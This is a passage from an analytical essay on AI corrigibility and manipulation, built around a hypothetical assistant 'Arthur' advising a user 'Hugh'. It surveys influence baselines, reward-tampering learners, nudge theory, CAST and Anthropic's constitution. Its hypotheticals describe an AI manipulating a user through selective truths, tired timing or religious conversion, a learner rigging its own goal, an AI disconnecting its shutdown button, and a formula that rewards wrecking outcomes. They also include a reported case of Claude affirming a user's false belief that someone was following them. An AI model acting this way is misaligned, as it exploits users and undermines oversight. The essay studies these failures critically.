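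Armstrong was more hopeful about weaker measures for AI advisers, such as making them indifferent to some of the human's choices or training them to give informative answers. At best, Armstrong expected these to turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". In the outlook model, that would be a large improvement.

### Influence compared with what?

Whether an answer influenced Hugh depends on what would have happened otherwise. "Otherwise" can mean at least four things, and in the example they lead to different conclusions.

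Suppose Hugh, without Arthur, would have relied on the hospital's leaflet, which gives only the survival figure, and had the operation. Suppose also that he has recently grown warier of surgery for reasons unrelated to Arthur and was on course to postpone it.

| Baseline | What Hugh does under it | Answer that leaves this unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur does nothing | Declines | The death figure |
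| Arthur never existed | Has the operation | The survival figure |
| Hugh's views drift as they otherwise would | Postpones | The full comparison |
| Arthur picks one of the three answers at random | Each of these, with a chance of one in three | None |

A developer who wanted to defend any of the three answers as free of influence could do so by choosing the right baseline.

Doing nothing is the easiest baseline to describe, but using it means assuming that silence is neutral. Hugh has come to expect answers, so silence alarms him. Under this baseline, Arthur could also keep quiet about the debt and be counted as having had no effect.

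Comparing Hugh with a Hugh who never had Arthur avoids that problem, but the comparison becomes less informative each year. The other Hugh might have a different job and friends, and might never have learned he was ill. Nobody can observe him, and it's unclear why the real Hugh should want to resemble him.

Using the course Hugh was already on as the baseline assumes that it deserves protection. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline without intervention works for limiting manipulation, but not where a person's existing course reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. Advertisers and other people's AI systems will have helped to set that course too. If Arthur had to keep Hugh on it to avoid influencing him, Arthur would have to push him back whenever an honest answer moved him off it, and that would put optimisation pressure on Hugh.

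Random choice at least keeps Arthur's aims out of the selection. But someone has to decide which replies are acceptable, and Hugh would probably object to having a medical decision made at random. A developer might instead use the AI's ordinary answer, if it had one. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) found that language models could endorse a mistaken belief about a treatment when the user's question assumed it, but followed the medical evidence when the question did. Even among conversations of several turns, 8.1% of those with a mistaken framing led to unsafe replies. So the ordinary answer already depends on how Hugh words his question.

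Kanwal and Tran call preventing AI from influencing preferences "an implausible goal" and propose limiting the influence. They let the baseline vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. If $\theta_t$ is the state of a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, they measure influence as a distance

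$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

and cap both its size at each step and its total over time. This is sensible where a suitable baseline exists, but the formula compares only averages. If Arthur tossed a coin and moved Hugh's outlook ten positions up or ten down, the average change would be zero and Arthur would use none of its allowance.

### When the reward function can change

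Carroll and colleagues compare whole distributions of outcomes, which would catch the coin toss. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing situation and receives a reward at each step. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change as well. It consists of

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),\ R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \rangle$$

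$S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of mental states the person could be in. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation and mental state, so an action can change both. $R_\theta$ is the rating that a person in state $\theta$ gives to a step.

A policy influences the person if it changes how likely each possible course of $\theta$ is, compared with a policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants conspiracy material and the converted Bob always does.

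They then compare eight objectives, each of which settles whose ratings count:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob for the sake of his later ratings |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old values |
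| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can still push people into things they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter the course of their values | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the values |
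| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Natural shifts reward resembles a path-specific objective. It lets people's values develop, so it avoids the lock-in of initial reward, but it can still harm Derek, the would-be poet. Without the assistant's influence, he would keep his ambition but not act on it, so an assistant that serves the values he would have had still pushes him into poetry. Privileged reward can fail in the same way if the designers choose the ambitious Derek's values.

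Myopic reward is the closest of the eight to present approval, though unlike MONA, it has no overseer who looks ahead. It fails when influencing the person raises reward immediately. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gradually destroys the user's trust. Optimizing over a longer horizon would reveal this loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored doing so.

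But longer horizons also make more kinds of influence worthwhile, so lengthening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence the person, and neither does shortening it. Carroll and colleagues prove that longer horizons have this effect in a simple class of cases, where a person has one of two possible sets of values and the AI can switch them from one to the other but never back. If the average real-time reward per step can be higher after the switch than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to switch. For instance, if switching Hugh loses 100 points but gains 1 point at every later step, the switch increases the total reward when more than 100 later steps remain.

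Constrained real-time reward forbids influence. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it then recommends is doing nothing. It would be even stricter for a helper like Arthur, because $\theta$ includes beliefs. Telling Hugh about a debt he would otherwise never have discovered changes how $\theta$ develops, so the rule would forbid it.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, allows influence that nobody would regret. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

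$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total of the ratings given by a person in state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that no other qualifying policy beats for some $\theta$ without being worse for another. This guarantees that no version of the person is worse off, on average, than if the AI had done nothing.

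It also gives every version of the person a veto. The original Bob vetoes any conspiracy material, which seems right. But if French lessons might turn Hugh into someone who thinks they were a waste of time, that future Hugh can veto them, even though the present Hugh asked for them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only option left, and Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in practice.

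Good and bad influence can also have the same mathematical form. Suppose we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy material with music practice. He hates the first session and loves every later one. Many people would now want the assistant to persist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, and conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure.

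Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people. Also, a person in their model can rate situations and actions, but can't directly rate a change from one $\theta$ to another. Christiano's answer to Armstrong relied on such a preference, that his AI should not try to change his values behind his back. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these preferences to the model. This could help Hugh accept French lessons while rejecting flattery, although it would still leave open which version of him should judge the change.

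### Learning a target that the learner can move

A helper that learns what Hugh wants while helping him can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would limit this, and illustrates them with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child will adopt whichever goal the parent names. Achieving that goal would earn the child 10 points if it is to become a banker and 1 point if it is to become a doctor.

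If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Learning is riggable in this case. It is unriggable if the agent's choices can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$, and has to stay so from any point the agent reaches. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $R$ is the reward function learned from it.

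Uninfluenceable learning is a stronger condition, in which facts about the world determine the goal and the agent can only discover them. If the parents agree, but the child does not yet know on what, asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, learning is unriggable but still influenceable. Each goal has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asks.

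A riggable learner can behave strangely. If asking the mother loses the child a point whatever the goal turns out to be, the child still asks her, because being a banker would then earn $10 - 1 = 9$ points, compared with 1 for being a doctor. In a small simulated world where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. While its goal was undecided, it could count half the banker's reward, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. Measured by the doctor goal, which it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1. A helper with this fault would avoid asking Hugh any question whose answer might make its job harder.

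Unriggable learning can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Losing on purpose is easy, so before the toss the agent reverses the goal so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half with or without the reversal, so the reversal does not count as rigging.

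Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence has the same gap. Suppose some event beyond Arthur's control gives Hugh an even chance of becoming religious this year. If Arthur could predict the outcome and always reversed it, the probabilities would be the same as if he had done nothing, so his actions would not count as influence under the definition.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to pursue the goal that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that someone would have put there "if we had not turned you on", because what the agent writes is no evidence of what that person would have written.

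This is the baseline in which Arthur never existed, and it is useful here because it stops Arthur from gaining by changing its own target. But it doesn't protect Hugh himself. Arthur could serve the wishes Hugh would have had if they had never met, and still transform him in the process. The target would also leave out anything Hugh learned with Arthur's help, including good reasons to change his mind.

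Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Preventing rigging is therefore hard to combine with Christiano's kind of corrigibility, in which the helper follows the current user and keeps accepting corrections. If Hugh can change Arthur's goal by speaking, Arthur can affect its goal by affecting what Hugh says. Designers could prevent this by specifying the learning process completely in advance, but then they would have to get it right before Hugh could point out its flaws.

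### The cafeteria

Economists and philosophers had debated unavoidable influence for years outside AI. Sunstein and Thaler describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because customers may not have a choice that is independent of the arrangement. Since she has to put something first, Sunstein and Thaler think she should try to make her customers better off and leave them free to choose otherwise.

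They make the same argument about pensions. When employers enrol workers automatically and let them opt out, far more workers save than when they have to sign up. Both rules set a default. Thaler and Sunstein later called such arrangements choice architecture. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines a nudge as any part of a choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Arthur's three answers fit this definition, since the operation and its risks are the same whichever answer Hugh hears. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), Sunstein told critics that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture, and that nudges preserve agency because people can still choose.

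In a 2010 essay quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch grant that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they deny that every way of shaping it is therefore equally innocent, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". An employer who designs a pension plan around workers' weaknesses, so that they will save more, replaces some of their control over their own deliberation with the employer's tactics, whereas offering a new plan just gives them another option.

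Hausman and Welch give the example of a government that hides the message "Brush your teeth!" in television programmes. People remain free not to brush, but Hausman and Welch think the hidden message could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining people who don't wear seat belts. A driver who grudgingly fastens a belt has at least decided to do it. They admit that rational persuasion may never be pure, since a smile or an air of authority can help persuade someone. But they still see a great difference between offering people facts and valid arguments and exploiting their inattention.

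Sunstein and Thaler's own evidence also weakens their positive advice. If people's preferences depend on the arrangement, the director can't simply consult those preferences to find out which arrangement serves people. Hausman's *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) makes this criticism of the later book *Nudge*, which uses people's "purified" preferences as the standard for correcting their choices. Behavioural economics suggests that people have no stable underlying ranking to purify. Arthur would face the same difficulty if it tried to choose the answer that leads to the decision Hugh "really" wants.

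### A helper that can predict the decision

Hausman and Welch's distinction is easy to apply to a director who has never noticed the effect of the order of the food, because she can't be using that effect. Once she has noticed, leaving the food where it is becomes a decision too. Arthur is always in the second position, since it foresees the effect of every answer it could give.

The reply still applies if "calculated" means that Arthur selected the answer for the decision it leads to. As with the letters, we can check this by changing the effect of each answer. Suppose Hugh would now decline the operation after hearing the full comparison and postpone it after hearing the death figure. Arthur will still give the full comparison if it chooses the answer that will leave Hugh with the most accurate understanding of the risks, but it will change its answer if it is trying to get him to postpone.

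Arthur still has to predict how its words will affect Hugh's beliefs, since otherwise it couldn't tell whether he would understand them. As with the French lessons, Hugh has asked for that effect. If Arthur predicts that Hugh will hear "10 in 100" and forget the other 90, then under the rule it should word the answer so that he remembers them.

Often, though, several answers would inform Hugh equally well. Arthur has to mention either survival or death first, and the order might decide whether Hugh has the operation. Tossing a coin would keep Arthur's predictions out of the choice of order, but chance would then settle some people's treatment. A fixed rule, such as always giving the survival figure first, would be more predictable but would push everyone who asks in the same direction. The developer who writes that rule is in the same position as the cafeteria director, but affects perhaps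 millions of people. Hausman and Welch's objection would apply if the developer chose the rule to get more people to have operations.

Arthur could instead ask Hugh what he wants to know. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that AI systems ask questions that open up an inquiry and stop designing choice architectures. Hugh would then do more of the deciding himself, which he may welcome. But the order and wording of the questions may still affect what he decides. Hugh may think differently about the operation if Arthur first asks what he hopes to do in the next five years than if it first asks what he fears most.

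Developers can't rely on users' ratings to reveal such effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI that tailored its advice to a person's context changed participants' decisions, but the researchers detected no change in how participants evaluated the AI. Those who received the tailored advice did report feeling more influenced, so they seem to have noticed something without rating the AI lower for it. To measure how much the order of two figures affects people's decisions, a developer would have to randomize the order and compare what users decide.

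## Telling manipulation from help, and what corrigibility can rule out

If Arthur can't answer a question about an operation without influencing Hugh, then corrigibility can't mean having no influence. It might still rule out illegitimate influence, which people usually call manipulation. That requires a way to tell manipulation from help, whether a written definition or a model that has learned from people's judgements.

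Zhu doubted that anything could, because manipulation did not seem to be a natural category. People often influence each other subtly while believing they are only helping, and an onlooker might call the same behaviour manipulative. Zhu thought an AI could also manipulate people while being completely open with them and believing it was helping.

This shows that the category has unclear boundaries, as most useful categories do. This matters more for an AI than for a person. Someone who wants to help a friend rarely searches through thousands of remarks for the most effective one that nobody could quite call manipulative, but an optimiser may do so if the result raises its score.

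### The religion case

Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to help him live as long as possible. Arthur works out that members of a congregation look after each other, so it converts Hugh to a religion. Dai described a similar case in the 2018 discussion, in which a separate overseer is supposed to stop the AI from manipulating its user but sees religious teaching as education, or wrongly thinks the user does. Dai argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education, so overseers have to rely on their own view or guess at the user's. If they judge wrongly, a helper that is sincerely trying to help will manipulate its user. Dai was inclined to call this a failure of corrigibility.

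Another commenter replied that the answer depends on what the user asked for. An AI that disconnects its own shutdown button because you told it to is only following your instruction, but one that does so because you asked it to keep you safe is incorrigible. By the same reasoning, an AI that educates or even manipulates you at your request is following your instructions, and refusing would make it less corrigible. The commenter was confident that an AI would be incorrigible if you asked it only for safety and it controlled your mind so that you wanted to spread it. The religion case seemed harder, because a conversion may affect how the user thinks about the AI but leaves every physical control working. The commenter conceded that the idea of corrigibility might be "fundamentally ill-defined" in that case.

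It is useful to distinguish asking for a change from asking for something else, but requests don't have clear limits. "Help me live longer" presumably allows Arthur to weaken Hugh's taste for cigarettes, and perhaps to encourage him to make friends. Few people would think it allows Arthur to change Hugh's beliefs about God, even if a new faith would improve his health as much.

A commenter on Christiano's 2017 essay on corrigibility ran into the same difficulty. The commenter wanted an AI to go by what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knew and it had not deliberately altered them. That rule excludes the conversion, but it needed an exception for people who want to be altered, such as someone who wants to get better at keeping to a diet or following a religion. Arthur could therefore say the same things to two people and be manipulating only the one who did not want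 to be altered.

### Whether misleading someone is easy to recognise

Christiano did not think an AI would need an exact definition. He argued in the 2017 essay that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is fairly easy compared with devising a misleading plan. He added that if an AI is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, it should not be hard to predict that the overseer would object. He expected these predictions to improve as AI became more capable, and thought developers would have plenty of evidence about them beforehand. He was mostly discussing situations like those in training. For unfamiliar ones, he put most hope in adversarial training, in which developers look for cases where a system fails and train it on them.

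But Arthur could convert Hugh without misleading him, by telling him only true things about the faith and the congregation. Whether Hugh would object depends on why Arthur chose those truths, so his reaction is easy to predict only if the plan states the reason. Hugh might approve "invite Hugh to a choir rehearsal" but reject "invite Hugh to a choir rehearsal so that he will come to believe in God".

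Christiano's claim is therefore most convincing when an AI plans explicitly and someone can inspect the whole plan, and less convincing when the selection happened earlier. The letter-writer that won a two-month trial by changing Hugh's taste could describe its plan fully and honestly without mentioning his taste, because it has no plan to change it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some say manipulation bypasses the person's reason. Others describe it as trickery that leads someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion, or as pressure that stops short of a threat, such as nagging or making the person feel guilty. It can also mean influence that works because the person doesn't notice it.

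To compare these accounts, suppose Arthur answers Hugh's questions about the faith truthfully, introduces him to friendly members of the congregation when he is lonely, and never mentions that it is trying to lengthen Hugh's life. A schoolteacher is a good comparison, since teachers change people on purpose and most of us approve.

| Manipulation as | Arthur converting Hugh | An ordinary teacher |
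|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly: Hugh weighs the arguments, but loneliness makes him receptive | Drills multiplication tables until pupils answer without thinking |
| Trickery | Depends on whether the faith is true, or on what Arthur believes | Tells pupils that electrons circle the nucleus like planets |
| Pressure | Comes later, when leaving the faith would cost Hugh his friends | Sets deadlines and gives marks |
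| Hidden influence | Yes, because Hugh doesn't know the purpose | Uses a game to practise fractions without saying so |

If manipulation means causing a mistake, as the trickery account says, we get the awkward result that an atheist overseer will think Arthur is manipulative and one who shares the faith won't. We can avoid this by asking whether Arthur itself thinks the arguments are good, which is easier to answer than a question about God. But this test doesn't count Dai's honest adviser as manipulative, even though the adviser gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and passes the mistake on to the user.

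Each account also counts something that good teachers do as manipulation. Teachers seem to be excused because their pupils, or the pupils' parents, have accepted this kind of teaching for this purpose. A teacher who used the same drills, games and marks to recruit pupils to a political party would not have this excuse. Whether the person agreed to the aim therefore matters, as well as the methods. The excuse is weakest for young children, who can't agree to much and whose parents may be cult members like those in Chwang's example.

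A developer can't tell manipulation from help by looking only at the result. Two versions of Hugh could hold the same beliefs and give the same reasons for them, even if one reached his faith through his own enquiries and the other was lured into it by Arthur. A goal that scores only the final state of the world would give both the same score. To exclude manipulation, the score would also have to depend on how Hugh came to his beliefs.

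People are especially wary of hidden influence because they can't resist what they don't notice. But a rule against secretly influencing Hugh would still let Arthur persuade him openly. Arthur could announce that it wanted to convert Hugh so that a congregation would look after him, then argue for the faith until he accepted it. Knowing Arthur's purpose and being able to end the conversation would protect Hugh, but much less so if Arthur were far better at making arguments persuasive than Hugh was at judging them.

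### Why penalising manipulation moves the problem

Suppose developers choose a definition anyway and penalise whatever it catches. Let $V(a)$ be Arthur's score for action $a$ before the penalty, let $D(a)$ be 1 if the definition counts the action as manipulation and 0 if not, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. Arthur then maximises

$$V(a) - \lambda D(a)$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, Arthur will avoid every action the definition covers and take the highest-scoring action that remains. If $V$ rewards getting Hugh to do something, Arthur will use the most effective way to get him to do it that the definition doesn't cover.

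For example, suppose Arthur's developer rewards it when Hugh renews his subscription, and Arthur can choose among four approaches:

| What Arthur does | Chance that Hugh renews |
|---|---|
| Lies about a rival service | 90% |
| Mentions only the rival's real faults | 85% |
| Makes a fair comparison late at night, when Hugh is too tired to think about it | 75% |
| Makes a fair comparison at a sensible time | 50% |

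If the developer penalises lying, Arthur switches to selective truths. If the developer penalises those too, Arthur waits until Hugh is tired. Hugh gets the fair comparison at a sensible time only if the developer has thought of every alternative and penalised it, and a real list of alternatives would be much longer than this one.

Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they filtered harmful conversations out of their training data. Their booking model stopped lying about tickets and started talking users out of their trips.

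This is why Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive to manipulate rather than penalise manipulation. If the developer scores Arthur on how accurately Hugh understands the two services, and ignores whether Hugh renews, offering a fair comparison at a sensible time can score highest without any penalty for manipulation.

But the developer then has to measure Hugh's understanding. If the score comes from asking Hugh how well informed he feels, Arthur can raise it by making him feel well informed even if he isn't. Arthur also has to explain the services without searching every possible message for the one that would affect Hugh most. One open problem researchers have listed in corrigibility is how an AI can tell people what it expects an action to do without optimising the message for its effect on them.

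Nayebi (2026) proposes another alternative to a single penalty, ranking an AI's goals so that safety goals such as deference, truthfulness and low impact come above its task. Under a strict ranking, no success at the task can make up for a lie, whereas an AI that is only penalized for lying will still lie if the reward is large enough. The safety goals still have to be defined so that they cover the right behavior. Truthfulness would not have helped Arthur choose among its three answers about Hugh's operation, because all three were true.

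### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, proposes removing the competing goals by training an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, an approach he calls CAST (corrigibility as singular target). If the AI also had the goal of finishing Hugh's accounts, it would have a reason to stop him from switching it off halfway through. Under CAST, it would work on the accounts only because Hugh asked, so it would have no reason to resist when he changed his mind.

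Harms describes a corrigible AI as one that treats itself as a flawed tool and helps its principal (the people in charge of it) find and fix its flaws. If they ask for coffee, it confirms what kind they want and checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind it taking the coffee before bringing it. It would also build them a biological weapon if they asked, after checking repeatedly that they understood the consequences. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw in the plan to build such an AI.

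In return, Harms expects developers to have more room for error. Most goals give an AI a reason to preserve them. An AI that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples might make only paperclips, but it would keep its interest in staples in case they became easier to make. But a largely corrigible AI would usually let its principal make it more corrigible.

This doesn't settle which version of the principal the AI should obey. Harms gives the example of an agent that changes Max on Tuesday to suit what he wanted on Monday. Monday's Max gets his way, but Tuesday's Max can't correct the agent if the change has removed his reason to. Odysseus asked for something milder. His men only had to ignore him until the ship had passed the Sirens, without changing what he wanted, and he could complain to them afterwards.

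A reader suggested to Harms that each instruction could carry a certain amount of approved influence, so "Teach me about philosophy" would allow the AI to change Hugh's mind to some extent. Harms found this promising but worried about how the AI would use the allowance. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with permission to influence Hugh might use it to make a deal with the propagandist, so the permission has to cover only the ordinary influence of philosophy lessons. The objection also applies to Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence, which limits how much an AI influences someone but not why.

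### A formula with a dangerous minus sign

Harms also tried to define mathematically what it means to give a person power. The idea was to measure how much better things go by a person's values when those values guide the person's actions than when some other values do. In simplified form, the AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn independently at random, and $f(v',v)$ is the outcome the AI produces for a person who has values $v'$ but acts as someone with values $v$ would. The formula scores both outcomes using $v$. Separating what people do from what they value was meant to make the AI respond to their instructions even if it knew their values perfectly.

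Suppose Hugh is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Getting the drink he prefers is worth 1, getting the other is worth 0, and having Arthur wreck the kitchen is worth −10. An obedient Arthur brings whatever Hugh asks for. A perverse Arthur brings the drink Hugh asks for only if Hugh doesn't prefer it, and wrecks the kitchen if he does.

| Values drawn | Obedient Arthur | Perverse Arthur |
|---|---|---|
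| $v$ and $v'$ are the same | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $-10 - (-10) = 0$ |
| $v$ and $v'$ differ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $1 - (-10) = 11$ |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The formula gives the perverse Arthur a higher score. When the two sets of values match, the terms cancel, so wrecking the kitchen doesn't change the score. When they differ, the wreckage affects only the subtracted term, so it raises the score. Real people usually ask for what they want, so the perverse Arthur would wreck the kitchen nearly every time. In 2025 Harms reported that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the universe by the standards of as many values as possible, a problem that nobody else who had read the work seems to have noticed.

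Dropping the second term fixes the tea example, because the obedient Arthur then scores 1 and the perverse one −4.5. But Harms saw that this version could still go wrong when instructions are vague. If most possible values would favour the AI gaining power, it might gather power until the person made their wishes clear. Harms kept the formula only as a cautionary tale.

Harms also accepted much of Gillen's criticism of the basin of attraction, and added that two minds can be almost equally corrigible but built completely differently. An AI that is almost corrigible might therefore need a new architecture to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could take it out of the basin. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target, but would prefer that people not build such an AI until they understand alignment much better.

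The failed formula counts against the idea that corrigibility is simple enough to write down safely. In his 2017 essay, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. The failure doesn't refute the proposal to make corrigibility the only goal, since developers could train on examples instead of a formula.

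### Learning which feedback to trust

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) takes a different approach and asks when an AI should trust the conclusions people will reach later. An AI that fully trusted its own future opinions, including those that people will train into it, would shut down on Tuesday if people would predictably say on Wednesday that it should have. This is a useful kind of corrigibility, because the AI acts on corrections before anyone has made them.

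It is also another version of later approval. If Arthur can flatter Hugh into training it to flatter him, Arthur expects to believe later that flattery is right, and so believes it now. Demski thinks the mistake is to treat all feedback as legitimate, and that Arthur should give weight to future feedback only if it comes about legitimately. This excludes feedback that Arthur gets by manipulating people or taking over the training process.

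This would give good answers in both earlier examples. Hugh's rating of 0.95 for the flattery would not count, because the flattery produced it. His rating of 0.9 for the blunt criticism would count, because he gave it after fixing his application and winning the money. Arthur could learn from what Hugh discovers later and still have no reason to corrupt him. But Arthur has to know which of Hugh's changes are legitimate, which is the question Chwang left open about consent.

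Demski doesn't expect a simple answer. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists dozens of features that can make reasoning trustworthy, such as valid logic, agreed assumptions and a chance for people to object. One is that nobody optimised the reasoning towards a particular conclusion. This resembles the test of whether Arthur would have chosen a different answer if its effects had been different. Another is that many people find the reasoning convincing once they hear it explained, but a very persuasive AI could achieve that for almost any conclusion.

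Because the standard is so complex, Demski wants people and AI systems to keep improving it together, starting from a version good enough to help them find and correct its errors. Demski admits that a standard could rule out many methods of manipulation and still lead to catastrophe because it missed a few. A commenter added that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy and that starting from different ones would lead to different results, so the process may not converge on a single standard.

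The approach still has some value because a learned standard can improve, unlike a fixed list of banned methods. But the basin argument holds only if small errors stay small, and Demski has not yet shown that they would.

### Whose permission counts

In these examples, Hugh is both the overseer and the person Arthur helps. A powerful AI is more likely to answer to a company or a government, so some critics think it would be dangerous to make AI corrigible. An AI that accepts any correction will accept one from whoever takes control of it, and people can wait to see how powerful it is before trying to take control. The critics would rather have developers train AI to be good, so that nobody could later turn it to worse ends.

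They also worry that if training repeatedly teaches a model that its makers must be able to overrule it and switch it off, the model may infer that it is the kind of system that needs such control. If it has otherwise learned to behave like a person, it may also resent the control as a person would.

Defenders reply that corrigibility matters most while an AI may still be faulty. Suppose an AI believes that shutting it down would cause a plague of giant frogs from the moon. Its developers need it to shut down anyway so they can find out what has gone wrong. Some defenders see corrigibility as a stage in developing an AI, which could end once people had good reason to trust the AI. This reply is strong for an AI under test, but it assumes that the developers will know when the stage should end.

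One defender also suggested that people in control of a very powerful AI would become more generous because they would have nothing left to fear. A critic answered that the AI would have made them safe, and so helped change their values. People who hope for this outcome are relying on the AI's influence over its overseers to be benign.

The dispute shows that an AI can be corrigible to one person and manipulate another. Harms deliberately separates the principal from ordinary users, whom the AI helps only because the principal told it to. If the principal is a subscription company, a perfectly corrigible Arthur could follow its orders to manipulate Hugh into renewing. To protect Hugh, a rule about authorised influence must require permission from the person the AI will influence.

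### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should not deceive or manipulate the people who oversee it, and should influence them only by legitimate means. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example by inventing a deadline.

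The constitution describes legitimate influence mainly by its methods. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or use bribes to convince people that something is true.

These tests work fairly well in the religion case. "The congregation would look after you if you were ill" is accurate and relevant to whether Hugh should join, but not to whether God exists. Under the constitution, Arthur could therefore suggest that Hugh try a choir or a congregation for the company, but could not use Hugh's loneliness to persuade him of a doctrine.

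Anthropic also tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test catches Arthur's silence about its purpose if Arthur would be uncomfortable explaining it. But a helper that sincerely believed it was saving Hugh's life might be comfortable explaining its purpose, and this is the kind of helper that worried Zhu. Requiring the helper to actually tell Hugh would be a stricter test, because he could then object.

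The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. The constitution also says Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people that nudging them even slightly toward those views could affect a whole society.

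Much of this depends on Claude's judgement about which emotions are relevant, when a view deserves balance, what counts as a weakness and what a user would endorse after thinking about it. Anthropic chose to have the constitution mostly explain the reasons for its guidance and keep firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. It would be hard to write a rule against ordinary manipulation that an optimiser could not get round. The drawback is that the constitution's protection against manipulation is only as good as the model's ability to recognise it. In December 2025, shortly before Anthropic published the new version, Claude's judgement failed when it confirmed to users that someone was following them, and they believed it.

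### Three things corrigibility might exclude

According to Christiano, the central case that corrigibility should exclude is an AI that optimises its behaviour to have some effect on the human. Depending on how we read "some effect", this could exclude all effects on the person, all effects that the AI aims for, or only those that it aims for and the person has not authorised.

| What Arthur does | Excluding all effects | Excluding all aimed effects | Excluding unauthorised aimed effects |
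|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Hugh about the debt so that he knows of it | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed if he wants Arthur to keep him informed |
| Teaches him French at his request | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Converts him so that he will live longer | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded unless he agreed to it |
| Writes letters in a style that suits him and happens to change his taste | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |

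No helper can avoid every effect, because even silence affects Hugh. If corrigibility excluded all effects, no AI could have it.

A helper can avoid aiming at any effect on Hugh, just as the guardian built a fence without trying to shape the child. But such a helper could inform Hugh, teach him or help him clarify what he wants only by accident. This restriction is coherent for an AI that designs bridges or proves theorems, but it contradicts the broad sense of corrigibility, which requires the AI to keep people informed.

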